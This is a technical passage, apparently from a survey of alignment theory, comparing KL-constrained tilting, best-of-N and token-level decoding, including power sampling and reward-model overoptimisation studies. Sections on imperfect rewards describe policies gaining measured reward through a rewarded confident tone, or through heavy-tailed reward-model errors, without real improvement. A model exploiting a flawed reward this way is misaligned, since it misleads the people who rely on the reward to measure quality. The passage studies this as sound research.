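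The theorem doesn't show that all responses have the same average, because if responses have permanent hidden types, each type can have its own average. The same reasoning applies to any additive reward. The unpredictable part of each token's reward averages out, and long memory can enter only through the token's expected reward given the text so far.

### What can imitate long memory

Studies of large corpora combine many documents, and differences between documents look like correlations that never weaken with distance. Suppose each token earns a reward with probability 0.6 in half of the documents and 0.4 in the other half, independently of the other tokens in its document. The autocorrelation of the rewards is then 0.04 at every distance across the whole corpus, although it is zero within each document. In alignment, this correlation disappears once the prompt is fixed, provided the prompt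 determines the kind of document. If the kind of document still varies between responses to the same prompt, it acts as a hidden type.

Errors in estimating mutual information from limited data produce a similar plateau. Chen and colleagues corrected for this in their measurements of token pairs by fitting a constant and subtracting it. The correction makes the power law much clearer, but it would also remove a real plateau.

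A gradual drift can imitate long memory within a single text. Suppose tokens are independent, but the probability of a reward rises steadily from 0.4 at the start of every long response to 0.6 at the end. Within one response, the variance of the number of rewards in a window of t tokens is about

0.247t + 0.0033t².

Beyond about 75 tokens the second term is larger, and H appears to approach 1. Across responses, however, the variance of the total reward is only 0.247m, about the same as without the drift. The drift therefore doesn't reduce the divergence needed for a given gain in reward. Altmann and colleagues assume that the statistics of a novel stay the same throughout, and the rise in entropy shows that this assumption often fails for model output.

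Short texts also can't distinguish a power law from a slow exponential. For example, correlations that fall with distance k as k^(−0.2) and an exponential with a decay length of 1,082 tokens can be scaled to agree at distances of 100 and 400 tokens. Between those distances they never differ by more than 5%, far less than the scatter in Ebeling and Pöschel's data, but at 10,000 tokens they differ by a factor of about 3,700. Both curves give nearly the same variance of total reward for a 400-token response, so the distinction hardly matters at that length, but it does matter when someone uses measurements on short responses to predict the behaviour of long ones.

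### The missing measurement of reward

To apply the theory to a real model, we need to know how the variance of total reward across responses to a single prompt grows with response length. No published study appears to have measured this.

Nakaishi and colleagues came closest to measuring the reward variance per token, which determines how much reward can be gained within a small divergence budget. They divided the variance of the number of proper nouns in a text by the text's length. This would equal the reward variance per token if the reward were the number of proper nouns, though few rewards resemble such a count. At temperatures below about 1, this ratio grew in proportion to length, as it would with a permanent hidden type. At higher temperatures it levelled off, as it would with short memory.

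*VL Norm* (2025) reports that, across 128 responses to a single mathematics question, the variance of the training gradient grew roughly in proportion to response length. This is little evidence about whether rewards have long memory. The gradient is a sum of one term per token, the derivative of that token's log-probability, and each term has mean zero given the earlier tokens. Ignoring the weight that each response receives for its reward, the terms are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum would grow in proportion to length even if rewards had long memory.

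Measuring the variance of reward directly would take fairly little compute. One could draw 500 responses to the same prompt, score the first 100 and the first 1,600 tokens of each, and compare the two variances. The variance at 1,600 tokens would be about 16 times the variance at 100 tokens with short memory and stable statistics, and about 49 times with H = 0.7. The sampling error in this ratio would be about 9% if the rewards were roughly Gaussian. The experiment requires a reward that can score part of a response. It should also record how often very high averages occur, because H alone doesn't determine how many samples best-of-N needs.

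## Rewards given to the whole response

A reward model's score for a finished response need not be a sum of scores for its tokens. When it isn't, whether best-of-N and tilting agree depends on the shape of the reward as well as on the dependence between tokens. They agree exactly under a pass/fail reward, however the tokens depend on each other, but a steeply curved reward can make them differ even when tokens are independent.

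### Pass or fail

Suppose a checker, such as a test suite for programs, gives each response 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Tilting the reference model multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor. This raises the pass rate but doesn't change the relative probabilities among passing responses or among failing ones.

Best-of-N does the same if it breaks ties at random. It fails only when all N draws fail, so its pass rate is

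μ = 1 − (1−p)^N.

When it passes, it returns a random passing draw, which has the same distribution as any passing response from the reference model. Best-of-N is therefore exactly the tilted distribution with

e^β = (1 − (1−p)^N) / (p (1−p)^(N−1)).

This argument doesn't involve individual tokens, so it holds for every length and every kind of dependence. But it does assume that best-of-N breaks ties at random. If best-of-N instead returned the shortest passing draw, it would favour short responses and the equality would fail.

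Since only the pass rate changes, the divergence from the reference model is

KL = μ log(μ/p) + (1−μ) log((1−μ)/(1−p)).

With a pass rate of 10% and N = 8, the new pass rate is 57%, β is about 2.48 and the divergence is 0.67 nats. The divergence is far below log N = 2.08, and also below the 1.20 given by the usual formula, log N − (N−1)/N. The table gives calculated values for p = 10%.

| Samples N | Pass rate | True KL in nats | Usual formula |
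|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 57% | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| 32 | 97% | 2.08 | 2.50 |
| 128 | 100% | 2.30 | 3.86 |

The true divergence never exceeds log(1/p) = 2.30, the divergence of a policy that always passes, while the formula grows without limit. This error matters when comparing methods on a chart. A tilted distribution with a true divergence of 1.20 nats passes 75% of the time, so plotting best-of-8 at 1.20 nats would make it look much worse than the optimum, even though best-of-8 lies exactly on the optimal curve.

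Beirami and colleagues proposed a better estimate of the divergence, which uses the probability of the response that best-of-N returns. The estimate doesn't help here because it assumes that no two responses have the same reward. Even if passing is common, each passing response may be extremely improbable, in which case the estimate reduces to the usual formula.

Dependence between tokens still affects how much divergence a given reward requires, but only through the pass rate p. Suppose a solution has 100 steps, each correct with probability 0.98, and passes only if every step is correct. If the steps are independent, the pass rate is 13%, and passing every time requires a divergence of 2.02 nats. Now suppose half of the responses use a method that never fails, and the other half use one that gets each step right with probability 0.96. The average accuracy per step is the same, but the pass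 rate is 51%, and passing every time requires 0.68 nats.

Reinforcement learning can reach the same pass rate with a much higher divergence than necessary. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that under a pass/fail reward alone, a model that keeps all its passing answers scores the same as one that always gives the same passing answer. In an example with five possible outputs, the three passing ones have probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. A model that always passes and keeps these answers in proportion has a divergence of log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. A model that always gives the first answer earns the same reward, but its divergence is log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats.

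A penalty on divergence favours keeping the original proportions, but a trained model may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. Dymetman compares two imperfect candidates for the same example. One passes 93% of the time and nearly keeps the original proportions, while the other passes 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. Using the example's probabilities, the second scores higher once the tilt strength exceeds about 16. A stronger tilt can therefore make training collapse onto a few answers, which would not happen with exact tilting or best-of-N.

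### A reward on the last token

Some rewards depend only on the final token, such as a verdict or the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Suppose the reward for the verdict is 0, 0.5 or 1, each with probability one third. Its standard deviation is then 0.41 whether the response has 10 tokens or 10,000. The reward doesn't concentrate as the response grows, because it isn't an average over tokens.

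A divergence budget therefore shouldn't scale with the number of tokens. Getting the best verdict every time requires log 3 ≈ 1.10 nats at any length. A budget of 0.01 nats per token allows 1 nat for a 100-token response, which is slightly too little, but 10 nats for a 1,000-token response, which is about nine times what is needed.

With a fixed total budget, the small difference between best-of-N and tilting also stays the same at every length. In this example, best-of-4 has an expected reward of 0.895, and tilting with the same divergence has 0.898. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.009 nats. Dividing this constant by m gives a value that approaches zero, but only because m grows.

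Li proved a bound for these rewards that doesn't depend on length. If changing the last token changes the reward by at most c, and the total direct influence on any token is at most α < 1, then

P(|r(Y) − E[r(Y)]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t²(1−α)²/c²).

The condition on influence is unnecessary. A reward that depends only on the last token lies in a range of width c, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single bounded variable gives the same bound without the factor (1−α)², however strongly the tokens depend on each other. Li's bound is weaker, and once α is above about 0.41 it exceeds 1 for every possible deviation.

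The stronger version also applies to any whole-response reward confined to a range of width c. Combined with Mroueh's inequality, it gives

gain in expected reward ≤ c √(KL/2).

If rewards range from 0 to 1, raising the expected reward by 0.3 requires a divergence of at least 0.18 nats, for any model and any response length. The required divergence can be much larger if good responses are rare.

When the reward depends only on the last token, dependence between tokens affects where in the response the divergence occurs, but not its total. Tilting changes the last token's probabilities but not the distribution of the earlier tokens given the last one, so the total divergence equals that of the last token's distribution. Tilting changes only the first token's probabilities if that token determines the reward, and only the last token's if the earlier tokens have no influence on it.

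### A curved function of an average

Best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards, so replacing r with any strictly increasing function of r doesn't change which response it returns. Tilting also uses the size of the differences between rewards.

Suppose tokens are independent, each is good with probability one half, and the reward is m s⁸, where s is the fraction of good tokens. This reward rises slowly when s is small and steeply when s is near 1. With δ = 0.0201, best-of-N returns responses with 60% good tokens, just as it does when the reward is the number of good tokens. Their reward per token is 0.6⁸ ≈ 0.017.

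The constrained optimum gets almost exactly twice as much reward, 0.033 per token. About 3% of its responses are nearly perfect, with 99.5% good tokens, and the rest are almost unchanged, with 51% good tokens. The divergence between best-of-N and the tilted distribution is 0.0115 nats per token, or about 11 nats for a 1,000-token response. In the limit of long responses, the two differ at every budget from about 0.0003 to 0.66 nats per token.

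The best-of-N reward is no longer a concave function of the budget. The same failure occurs with a permanent hidden type, but here it comes from the reward instead of the text. A reward with diminishing returns, such as √s, doesn't cause it, because the average s that best-of-N reaches is a concave function of δ when tokens are independent, and an increasing concave function of a concave function is also concave.

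Rescaling the reward can also make best-of-N match a tilt. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) writes best-of-N as a tilt by rank, using F(y), the probability that a reference response scores no higher than y. When rewards vary continuously, the factor N F(y)^(N−1) from the single-token case is exactly the tilt for the reward log F(y) with β = N − 1. This holds for whole responses under any dependence between tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar's exponential condition describes the rewards that are already linear in log F.

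Best-of-N is therefore always optimal for some reward that ranks responses in the same order as the original reward. Under long memory, it differs from tilting because of the sizes of the rewards, not the ranking of the responses.

This matters for experiments that report win rates, the probability that an aligned response beats one from the reference model. When rewards vary continuously, best-of-N wins with probability N/(N+1) and has a divergence of log N − (N−1)/N, so its curve is the same for every model and reward. Best-of-4 wins 80% of the time, and the highest possible win rate at the same divergence is 80.4%. The difference is largest at N = 2, where it is about one percentage point. You therefore can't tell from a chart of win rates against divergence whether rewards have long memory, and a trained model that falls well below best-of-N on the chart is also well below the optimum.

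### Tails and the square-root bound

For rewards on their original scale, the upper limit on what any method can gain depends on the tails of the reward. A later version of the paper on the square-root bound, by Mroueh and Apoorva Nitsure, appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. The bound doesn't need an additive reward or independent tokens, only tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. For somewhat heavier tails, known as sub-gamma, Mroueh proves that the gain is at most

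√(2σ² KL) + c KL,

where c measures how heavy the tail is. The second term matters most at large divergences.

Mroueh's 2024 preprint also bounds the undivided divergence between best-of-N and tilting, for rewards between −M and M, and relates the bound to the claim that this divergence vanishes as N grows. With N = e^K, the bound is

√(2π) Mβ (e^(2Mβ) − 1) e^(−K/2).

The bound can't support that claim because it grows with K. A tilt of strength β has a divergence K of at most 2Mβ nats, so e^(2Mβ) is at least e^K.

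If the tail is heavier than every exponential, no limit of this kind exists. Suppose the reward exceeds x with probability x⁻³ for every x above 1. Best-of-1,000 has an expected reward of about 13.5 and a divergence of 5.9 nats. A mixture policy that draws 1% of its responses from those with rewards above 1,000, and the rest from the reference model, has an expected reward of about 16.5 and a divergence of only 0.15 nats. A mixture is therefore better than best-of-N when tails are heavy, as it is when good stretches are long.

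In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model, even with a penalty on divergence. However, when they searched for the highest scores that reward models give, the results were consistent with light-tailed errors.

Aouad and colleagues examined the reward distribution for each of four prompts, using 8,192 responses per prompt. All four distributions had a longer tail toward low rewards, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. For comparison, a Gaussian has skewness 0, and the shifted exponential for which best-of-N and tilting agree exactly has skewness −2. The four distributions show no sign of the heavy upper tail that would make best-of-N perform much worse than tilting, but four prompts are too few to be conclusive.

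### Measured curves

The best-known comparison of best-of-N and reinforcement learning is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. The models they aligned were versions of GPT-3, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters. The reward models had 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6 billion. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gain in gold reward with

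best-of-N: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1).

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't hold at very small divergences, because it implies that the gain divided by d becomes infinite as d approaches zero, which the square-root bound rules out for light-tailed rewards. They also warn that it probably fails there.

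Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same reward, and to reach the point where further optimisation lowered the gold reward. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the reward that each method was maximising. They concluded that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, since a model can move away from its starting point in ways that don't affect reward.

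*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' win rates, with half the error of a quadratic fit. Beirami and colleagues cite three studies, including that of Gao and colleagues, in which best-of-N had at least as good a trade-off between win rate and divergence as reinforcement learning.

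*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports that its training method, DAR, earned more reward than other reinforcement learning methods at a lower divergence on three datasets. But the paper measures divergence differently for DAR, plotting a weighted combination of the divergences from the initial model and from the model's current version during training. The second divergence is likely to be much smaller, which would make DAR look more efficient.

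The comparison by Aouad and colleagues is the newest and the closest to the theory. They drew 8,192 responses of up to 1,024 tokens for each of 128 prompts. They applied best-of-N and tilting to the same responses, which removes any error from training a model. For each method, they recorded how the highest gold reward changed with M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. With the smallest reward model, a curve of the form a + b√log M explained 99.2% of the variance for best-of-N and 99.1% for tilting. With the largest, it explained 97.2% and 97.0%.

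These fits show that both methods benefit from more data in the same way, but not that they get the same reward at the same divergence, since two curves can fit equally well and have different heights. The pool also limits tilting, which can't use more than log 8,192 ≈ 9.0 nats per prompt or favour a kind of response too rare to appear in the pool. If the optimum mixes ordinary responses with excellent ones that occur once in a million, this experiment would miss the difference.

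### Why reinforcement learning used more divergence

Long-range dependence can't explain why reinforcement learning did worse than best-of-N in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Tilting earns the most reward possible at any given divergence, with or without long-range dependence, so dependence can make best-of-N fall below that optimum but never exceed it. A trained model that earns less of the reward it is maximising than best-of-N does at the same divergence must therefore be further from the optimum. Heavy tails also favour tilting over best-of-N, so they can't explain the result either.

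Imperfect optimisation is the most likely cause, and the experiments provide direct evidence of it. Gao and colleagues trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and in most runs didn't penalise divergence from the initial model. Adding a penalty increased the reward the model was trained to maximise at the same divergence, which would have been impossible if the runs without one had been on the optimal curve. The penalty didn't measurably improve the gold reward at a given divergence, though they caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

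Errors in the divergence are a weaker explanation. Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence for best-of-N with the usual formula, which gives an upper bound, so the true gap may be larger than the published one. For trained models, the divergence is estimated from samples. Tang, Chen and He (2026) note in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that training often clips this estimate to limit the effect of extreme log-ratios. If the log-ratios are spread roughly symmetrically around their mean, clipping them at equal positive and negative limits pulls the estimate towards zero. This would make reinforcement learning look more efficient than it is, whereas an error that created the gap would have to make it look less efficient.

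Differences between prompts can also produce a gap in favour of the optimum. KL-constrained reinforcement learning usually limits the average divergence over prompts, so it can use more where rewards vary more, whereas best-of-N uses the same N for every prompt. Suppose rewards are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 for half of the prompts and 3 for the others. Using the same divergence on every prompt then achieves 89% of the highest gain possible for that average divergence. A 10% advantage for tilting over best-of-N would therefore not be enough to show an effect of memory.

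One could isolate that effect by comparing best-of-N with exact tilting separately for each prompt, using raw rewards, the true divergence and several response lengths. None of the experiments described here makes this comparison, and their results are compatible with both short and long memory in rewards.

### When the reward is wrong

An imperfect reward model may give its highest scores to responses that aren't the best. If its error is at most ε on every response, the gain in true reward differs from the gain in measured reward by at most 2ε times the total variation distance between the aligned and reference models. Mroueh shows that this distance is at most about 0.65 for best-of-8, so the gains differ by at most about 1.3ε. Real reward models may have much larger errors on unusual responses, and strong optimisation makes those responses more likely.

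Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, studied whether soft best-of-N, which picks among the draws at random in favour of higher rewards, reduces this problem. For rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they proved that its divergence from the reference model is at most

log( N / (1 + (N−1)e^(−β)) ).

This is zero at β = 0 and approaches log N as β grows. Their bound on the loss of true reward for ordinary best-of-N depends on the reward model's largest error over all responses. For soft best-of-N, the bound depends on an average of the errors that gives extra weight to large ones, plus a term that shrinks as β grows. An intermediate β can therefore give a better guarantee than ordinary best-of-N when the reward model is poor, but ordinary best-of-N has the better guarantee when the reward model is exact.

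They tested this with OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, with up to 256 samples per prompt. With a strong reward model, more samples made the answers less harmful. Ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N when the reward model was weak, and soft selection reduced this decline. The effect was small, since all scores with the weak reward model were roughly between 0.48 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

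Aminian and colleagues replaced each reward with its rank among reference responses before applying their theory. Ranking avoids counting a change of scale as an error, but it also removes the effect of memory on the size of rewards. On the original scale, memory can matter a lot when it affects the error differently from the true reward.

Gao and colleagues give a simple model of this. If the measured reward is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are Gaussian, the true reward rises by only a share of the measured gain:

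variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of error).

Suppose the true reward is the sum of m independent token scores, each with variance 1, so its variance is m. Suppose also that the reward model gives extra reward for a confident tone, which a response keeps throughout, and that this adds the same error to every token's score. If that error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the total error has a variance of 0.01m².

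| Tokens m | Share of measured gain that is real | True gain compared with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% |

The last column compares gains at the same divergence, and its figures apply to both tilting and best-of-N in the Gaussian approximation. At 10,000 tokens, the gain in measured reward is about ten times what it would be without the error, but almost all of it comes from a more confident tone. If true quality also persisted through the whole response, its variance would grow as m² too, and its share of the gain would not fall towards zero.

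## Decoding token by token or response by response

Tilting and best-of-N both act on whole responses, but a language model generates one token at a time. Applying the reward at each token would take much less computation. For independent tokens with an additive reward, tilting each token is the same as tilting the whole response. But *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that selecting among whole responses takes exponentially more samples than selecting among candidates for each token. When tokens depend on each other, tilting each token no longer gives the same distribution as tilting the whole response.

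### Selecting tokens and selecting responses

Suppose each token is a fair coin toss and the reward is the number of heads. Drawing two candidates for each token, and keeping a head if there is one, gives heads 75% of the time. Since the reward for each toss is pass/fail, this is exactly the tilted distribution with β = log 3, and its divergence from the fair coin is 0.131 nats per token. A response of 100 tokens requires 200 single-token draws.

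Best-of-N on whole responses does far worse. A response of 100 tosses has at least 75 heads with probability 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, so finding one takes about 3.5 million responses, or 350 million tokens. Choosing among the draws more cleverly wouldn't help much, because any method that returns one of N draws can multiply a response's probability by at most N. Its divergence is therefore at most log N, so reaching the tilted distribution's divergence of 13.08 nats requires at least 480,000 draws.

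The paper also bounds the error of soft best-of-N. Applying its bound for a single symbol to a response of m tokens gives

KL(q_β ‖ soft best-of-N) ≤ log( 1 + ((1+c)^m − 1)/N ),

where c is the variance of exp(β × reward) for one token, divided by the square of its mean. The printed bound for blocks has c^m in place of (1+c)^m − 1. With c = 0.25, as in the coin example, the printed version would wrongly imply that longer responses need fewer samples.

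Selecting token by token requires a reward for every candidate token. According to the paper, a reward model that needs a lot of compute can be impractical to run at every step.

### When the reward comes later

A two-token example shows how dependence makes the two kinds of tilting differ. The first token is A or B with equal probability. A gets a reward of 1, and the token after it gets 0. B gets 0, and the token after it gets 3 or 0 with equal probability.

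With β = 1, a token-level tilt multiplies the odds of A by e, because A earns 1 more than B immediately. This raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.73. A sequence-level tilt instead weights each response by the exponential of its total reward. Responses that start with A have weight e ≈ 2.72, and those that start with B have an average weight of (e³ + 1)/2 ≈ 10.54, so the probability of A falls from 0.5 to 0.205.

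| Distribution | Probability of A | Expected total reward | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Token-level, β = 1 | 0.73 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| Sequence-level, β = 1 | 0.20 | 2.48 | 0.59 |
| Sequence-level, β = 0.61 | 0.34 | 2.05 | 0.25 |

The last row compares the two methods at the same divergence, where the sequence-level tilt gains 0.80 over the reference model and the token-level tilt gains 0.25.

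As the token-level tilt gets stronger, expected reward peaks at about 1.56 near β = 0.6, then falls to 1.24 by β = 2, slightly below the reference model's. In the limit, the method always chooses A and earns 1. On a plot of reward against divergence, this decline looks like overoptimisation of a faulty reward, although the reward here is perfect.

### How the gap grows with length

As with Markov chains, the token-level tilt leaves out a factor for future reward, the average of exp(β × reward still to come). In the example this factor is 1 after A and 10.54 after B.

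How much these factors differ between candidate tokens depends on how long a token's influence lasts. If the influences of distant tokens have a finite sum B, and each later token's reward depends only on that token, the ratio between two candidates' factors is at most e^B. This bound doesn't depend on how much of the response remains, though the correction can still matter at every step.

A permanent choice has no such limit. Suppose the first token earns no reward but determines whether each later token earns one with probability 0.9 or 0.1. A sequence-level tilt can reach an average reward of 0.9 by always choosing the better first token, which takes 0.69 nats of divergence at any length. A token-level tilt doesn't change the first token's probabilities, so it has to raise the reward at each later token separately. By our calculation, an average of 0.9 then takes 0.73 nats per token, or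 733 nats over 1,000 tokens.

Correlations that decay as a power law don't always cause such a loss. In the Gaussian moving-average source with H = 0.8, a random shock raises the total of later rewards by an amount that grows as the remaining length to the power 0.3, so the effect is about four times as large with 10,000 tokens remaining as with 100. Token-level tilting ignores this effect, but a shock that raises the current reward also raises later ones, so a stronger tilt makes up for most of the loss. In the limit of long responses, token-level tilting achieves 97% of the best possible gain at the same divergence. It fails when the immediate reward is a poor predictor of later rewards, as with A and B, and long memory increases the resulting loss.

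### Learning or sampling the correction

One way to estimate the correction is to train a value function, a network that predicts future reward from the text so far. *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2026) lists several earlier methods that tilt each next token's probability by a reward or a value, including controlled decoding (Mudgal and colleagues, 2024).

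The token probabilities depend on which quantity the network predicts. If it predicts the average reward after B, which is 1.5, A gets a probability of 0.38. The exact tilt instead uses the logarithm of the average exponential, log 10.54 ≈ 2.36, which gives A a probability of 0.205. The two predictions nearly agree when β is small or future rewards vary little. When a few continuations are much better than the rest, using the average undervalues the tokens that can lead to them.

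The other option is to sample continuations, called rollouts, and average exp(β × reward) over them. With a single rollout after B, the estimate is either 1 or 20.1, and the resulting probability of A averages 0.42. With eight rollouts, it averages 0.22. These averages are biased because the probability is a ratio, and the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of averages. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) prove that this bias shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of rollouts. They then use the jackknife, which combines the estimate with versions that each leave out one rollout, to make the bias shrink like 1/n².

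Rollouts become less reliable as the remaining text gets longer. If tokens are independent, the relative variance of one rollout's estimate is (1+c)^L − 1 with L tokens remaining, the same quantity that makes it hard to select whole responses. In this case, the exact correction is the same for every candidate token and cancels, but the sampling errors do not cancel. Shorter rollouts reduce this noise but miss rewards that arrive later.

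### Power sampling

The most thorough comparisons of token-level and sequence-level tilting use the model's own log-probability as the reward, r(y) = log Q(y). Tilting with strength β gives a distribution proportional to Q(y)^(1+β), called the power distribution. Most experiments use β = 3, which raises each response's probability to the fourth power before rescaling. The token-level version raises each next-token probability to the fourth power and rescales, which is the same as sampling at temperature 1/4.

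In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) proposed the power distribution as a way to improve reasoning without training and proved that it differs from low-temperature sampling. The correction for a token is the sum of the fourth powers of the probabilities of all its continuations. This sum is large when a few continuations are very likely and small when many are about equally likely.

Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has to add 2 and 2. The model plans first 40% of the time, and then answers correctly 95% of the time. Otherwise it guesses and is right 55% of the time. At temperature 1/4, it plans only 16.5% of the time, because guessing is the more likely first token. Under the power distribution, it plans 55% of the time. These numbers give a 71% chance of a correct answer for the original model, 74% at low temperature and 86% under the power distribution.

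This works because planning leads to a predictable answer that is usually right. But the most predictable answer can be wrong. Suppose three correct solutions have probability 0.2 each, a single wrong one has 0.3, and the remaining 0.1 is spread over many other answers. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power makes the wrong solution more likely than the three correct ones combined.

In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found a related problem with self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over the final answers of several responses. Replacing ordinary samples with power samples lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage points. They also showed that a fixed exponent changes the response distribution far more for some problems than for others. For small β, the divergence is β²/2 times the variance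 of log Q(y), which is the small-budget rule with log-probability as the reward. Long memory in the log-probabilities would therefore make the same exponent change the distribution more for longer responses.

### Scores and generated tokens

Karan and Du sample from the power distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Their sampler extends the response by 192 tokens at a time at temperature 1/4. After each extension it makes ten attempts at revision. Each attempt picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts the new version with probability

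min{ 1, [Q(new)⁴ × g(old)] / [Q(old)⁴ × g(new)] },

where g is the probability of writing that version at temperature 1/4. With enough attempts, the results would follow the power distribution exactly.

Power sampling scored 1.5 to 14.7 points higher than sampling at temperature 1/4 on mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science questions (GPQA) with each of three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. But it generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500, so the two methods didn't use equal compute. The number of generated tokens grows as the square of the response length, because each attempted revision rewrites half of the existing text on average.

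Ji and colleagues replaced the revisions with rollouts, using eight candidates at each step and eight rollouts per candidate. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) generated 64 responses in parallel and periodically replaced the less promising ones with copies of the promising ones. Both groups also tested best-of-N, with the model's own log-probability as the reward. The table gives the percentage of MATH500 problems solved.

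| Method | Responses' worth of tokens | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 1 | 49.8 | 49.6 | Karan and Du |
| Temperature 1/4 | 1 | 62.8 | 69.0 | Karan and Du |
| Best-of-32 | 32 | 65.0 | 68.4 | Ji and colleagues |
| Best-of-64 | 64 | 67.0 | 71.4 | Azizi and colleagues |
| Majority vote of 16 | 16 | 67.0 | 78.9 | Ji and colleagues |
| Power sampling, revisions | about 9 | 70.6 | 74.8 | Karan and Du |
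| Power sampling, rollouts | not reported | 70.8 | 75.8 | Ji and colleagues |
| Power sampling, parallel | up to 64 | 71.5 | 76.1 | Azizi and colleagues |

A single response at temperature 1/4 does about as well as best-of-32, much as selecting tokens was more efficient than selecting responses in the coin example. Best-of-32 can diverge from the original model by at most log 32 ≈ 3.5 nats over the whole response, while a lower temperature changes the distribution of every token without extra samples.

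The comparison with best-of-64 is the closest to equal compute, since both methods generated 64 responses. Power sampling scored higher by 4.5 and 4.7 points, but its candidates were sampled at temperature 1/4, while the best-of-N candidates came from the base model, so the difference could come from the lower temperature rather than the sequence-level correction. Majority voting also beat every form of power sampling on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with only 16 responses.

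For these two models, the parallel method took only 1.5 to 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling because a graphics processor can run the 64 candidates side by side, although it still has to compute all of them.

### Whether the samplers reach their target

The parallel method also measures the gap between the two kinds of tilting. It draws tokens at temperature 1/4 and, at every step, multiplies each candidate's weight by the sum of the fourth powers of the next-token probabilities. Until the method copies candidates, the weight is proportional to the ratio between a prefix's probability under the power distribution for that length and its probability at low temperature, so all weights would be equal if the two distributions agreed.

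Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, tracked the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted candidates that would be as informative as the actual ones. It fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens. If the log weights are roughly Gaussian, this eightfold drop corresponds to a variance of log 8 ≈ 2.1 and a divergence of about 1 nat between the two distributions.

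Talwar and colleagues say this variance grows linearly with length, which would put the divergence at about 33 nats at 2,048 tokens. Linear growth assumes that the model's uncertainty has short memory along the response. If H were instead 0.7, the median that an earlier study found for token log-probabilities in human text, the divergence would be about 133 nats. These are rough extrapolations from one short window, but they suggest the gap is already large at ordinary response lengths.

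Copying candidates keeps the weights under control but reduces variety. By the end of one run, the 64 responses shared only six distinct openings. The log-probabilities of the results also barely changed when Talwar and colleagues changed the exponent, although the power distribution should change a lot. They found a similar problem with rollouts, whose log-probabilities differ so much that the single most probable one determines the average.

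They then tried a simpler procedure that generates several responses at low temperature and periodically keeps the most probable prefixes. It largely reproduced the gains of parallel power sampling. When they instead trained a model to approximate the power distribution more closely, the results improved on low-temperature sampling only for some models and tasks. The gains in the table are therefore better evidence for searching among probable responses than for sequence-level tilting.

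Power sampling has worked less well on longer problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied the revision method to three base models with a limit of 8,192 tokens. It scored 2.35 to 3.5 points higher than sampling at temperature 0.6 on MATH-500, but showed no consistent gain on problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition. With Qwen3-8B-Base, it solved 16.7% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 20.0% for ordinary sampling. Across AIME as a whole, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

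This doesn't show that length caused the failure, because the AIME problems are also more difficult. The sampler also had fewer revision attempts relative to the length of the text. It used 16 blocks, as Karan and Du did, so each could be 512 tokens long instead of 192, with the same ten attempts at revision. A cleaner test would vary solution length at a fixed difficulty and increase the number of attempts in proportion to length.

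### A few tokens with large effects

The correction may matter at only a small share of positions. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, report that the power distribution differs from the original model mainly at scattered clusters of uncertain tokens. They therefore direct revisions to those clusters, so the amount of computation depends on a response's total uncertainty instead of its length.

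Zhang and colleagues tested how much individual tokens matter by taking some from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B-Base generated each response, but wherever its most probable next token differed from the trained model's, they used the trained model's token. If training comes close to the sequence-level optimum, the trained model's next-token probabilities already account for later rewards.

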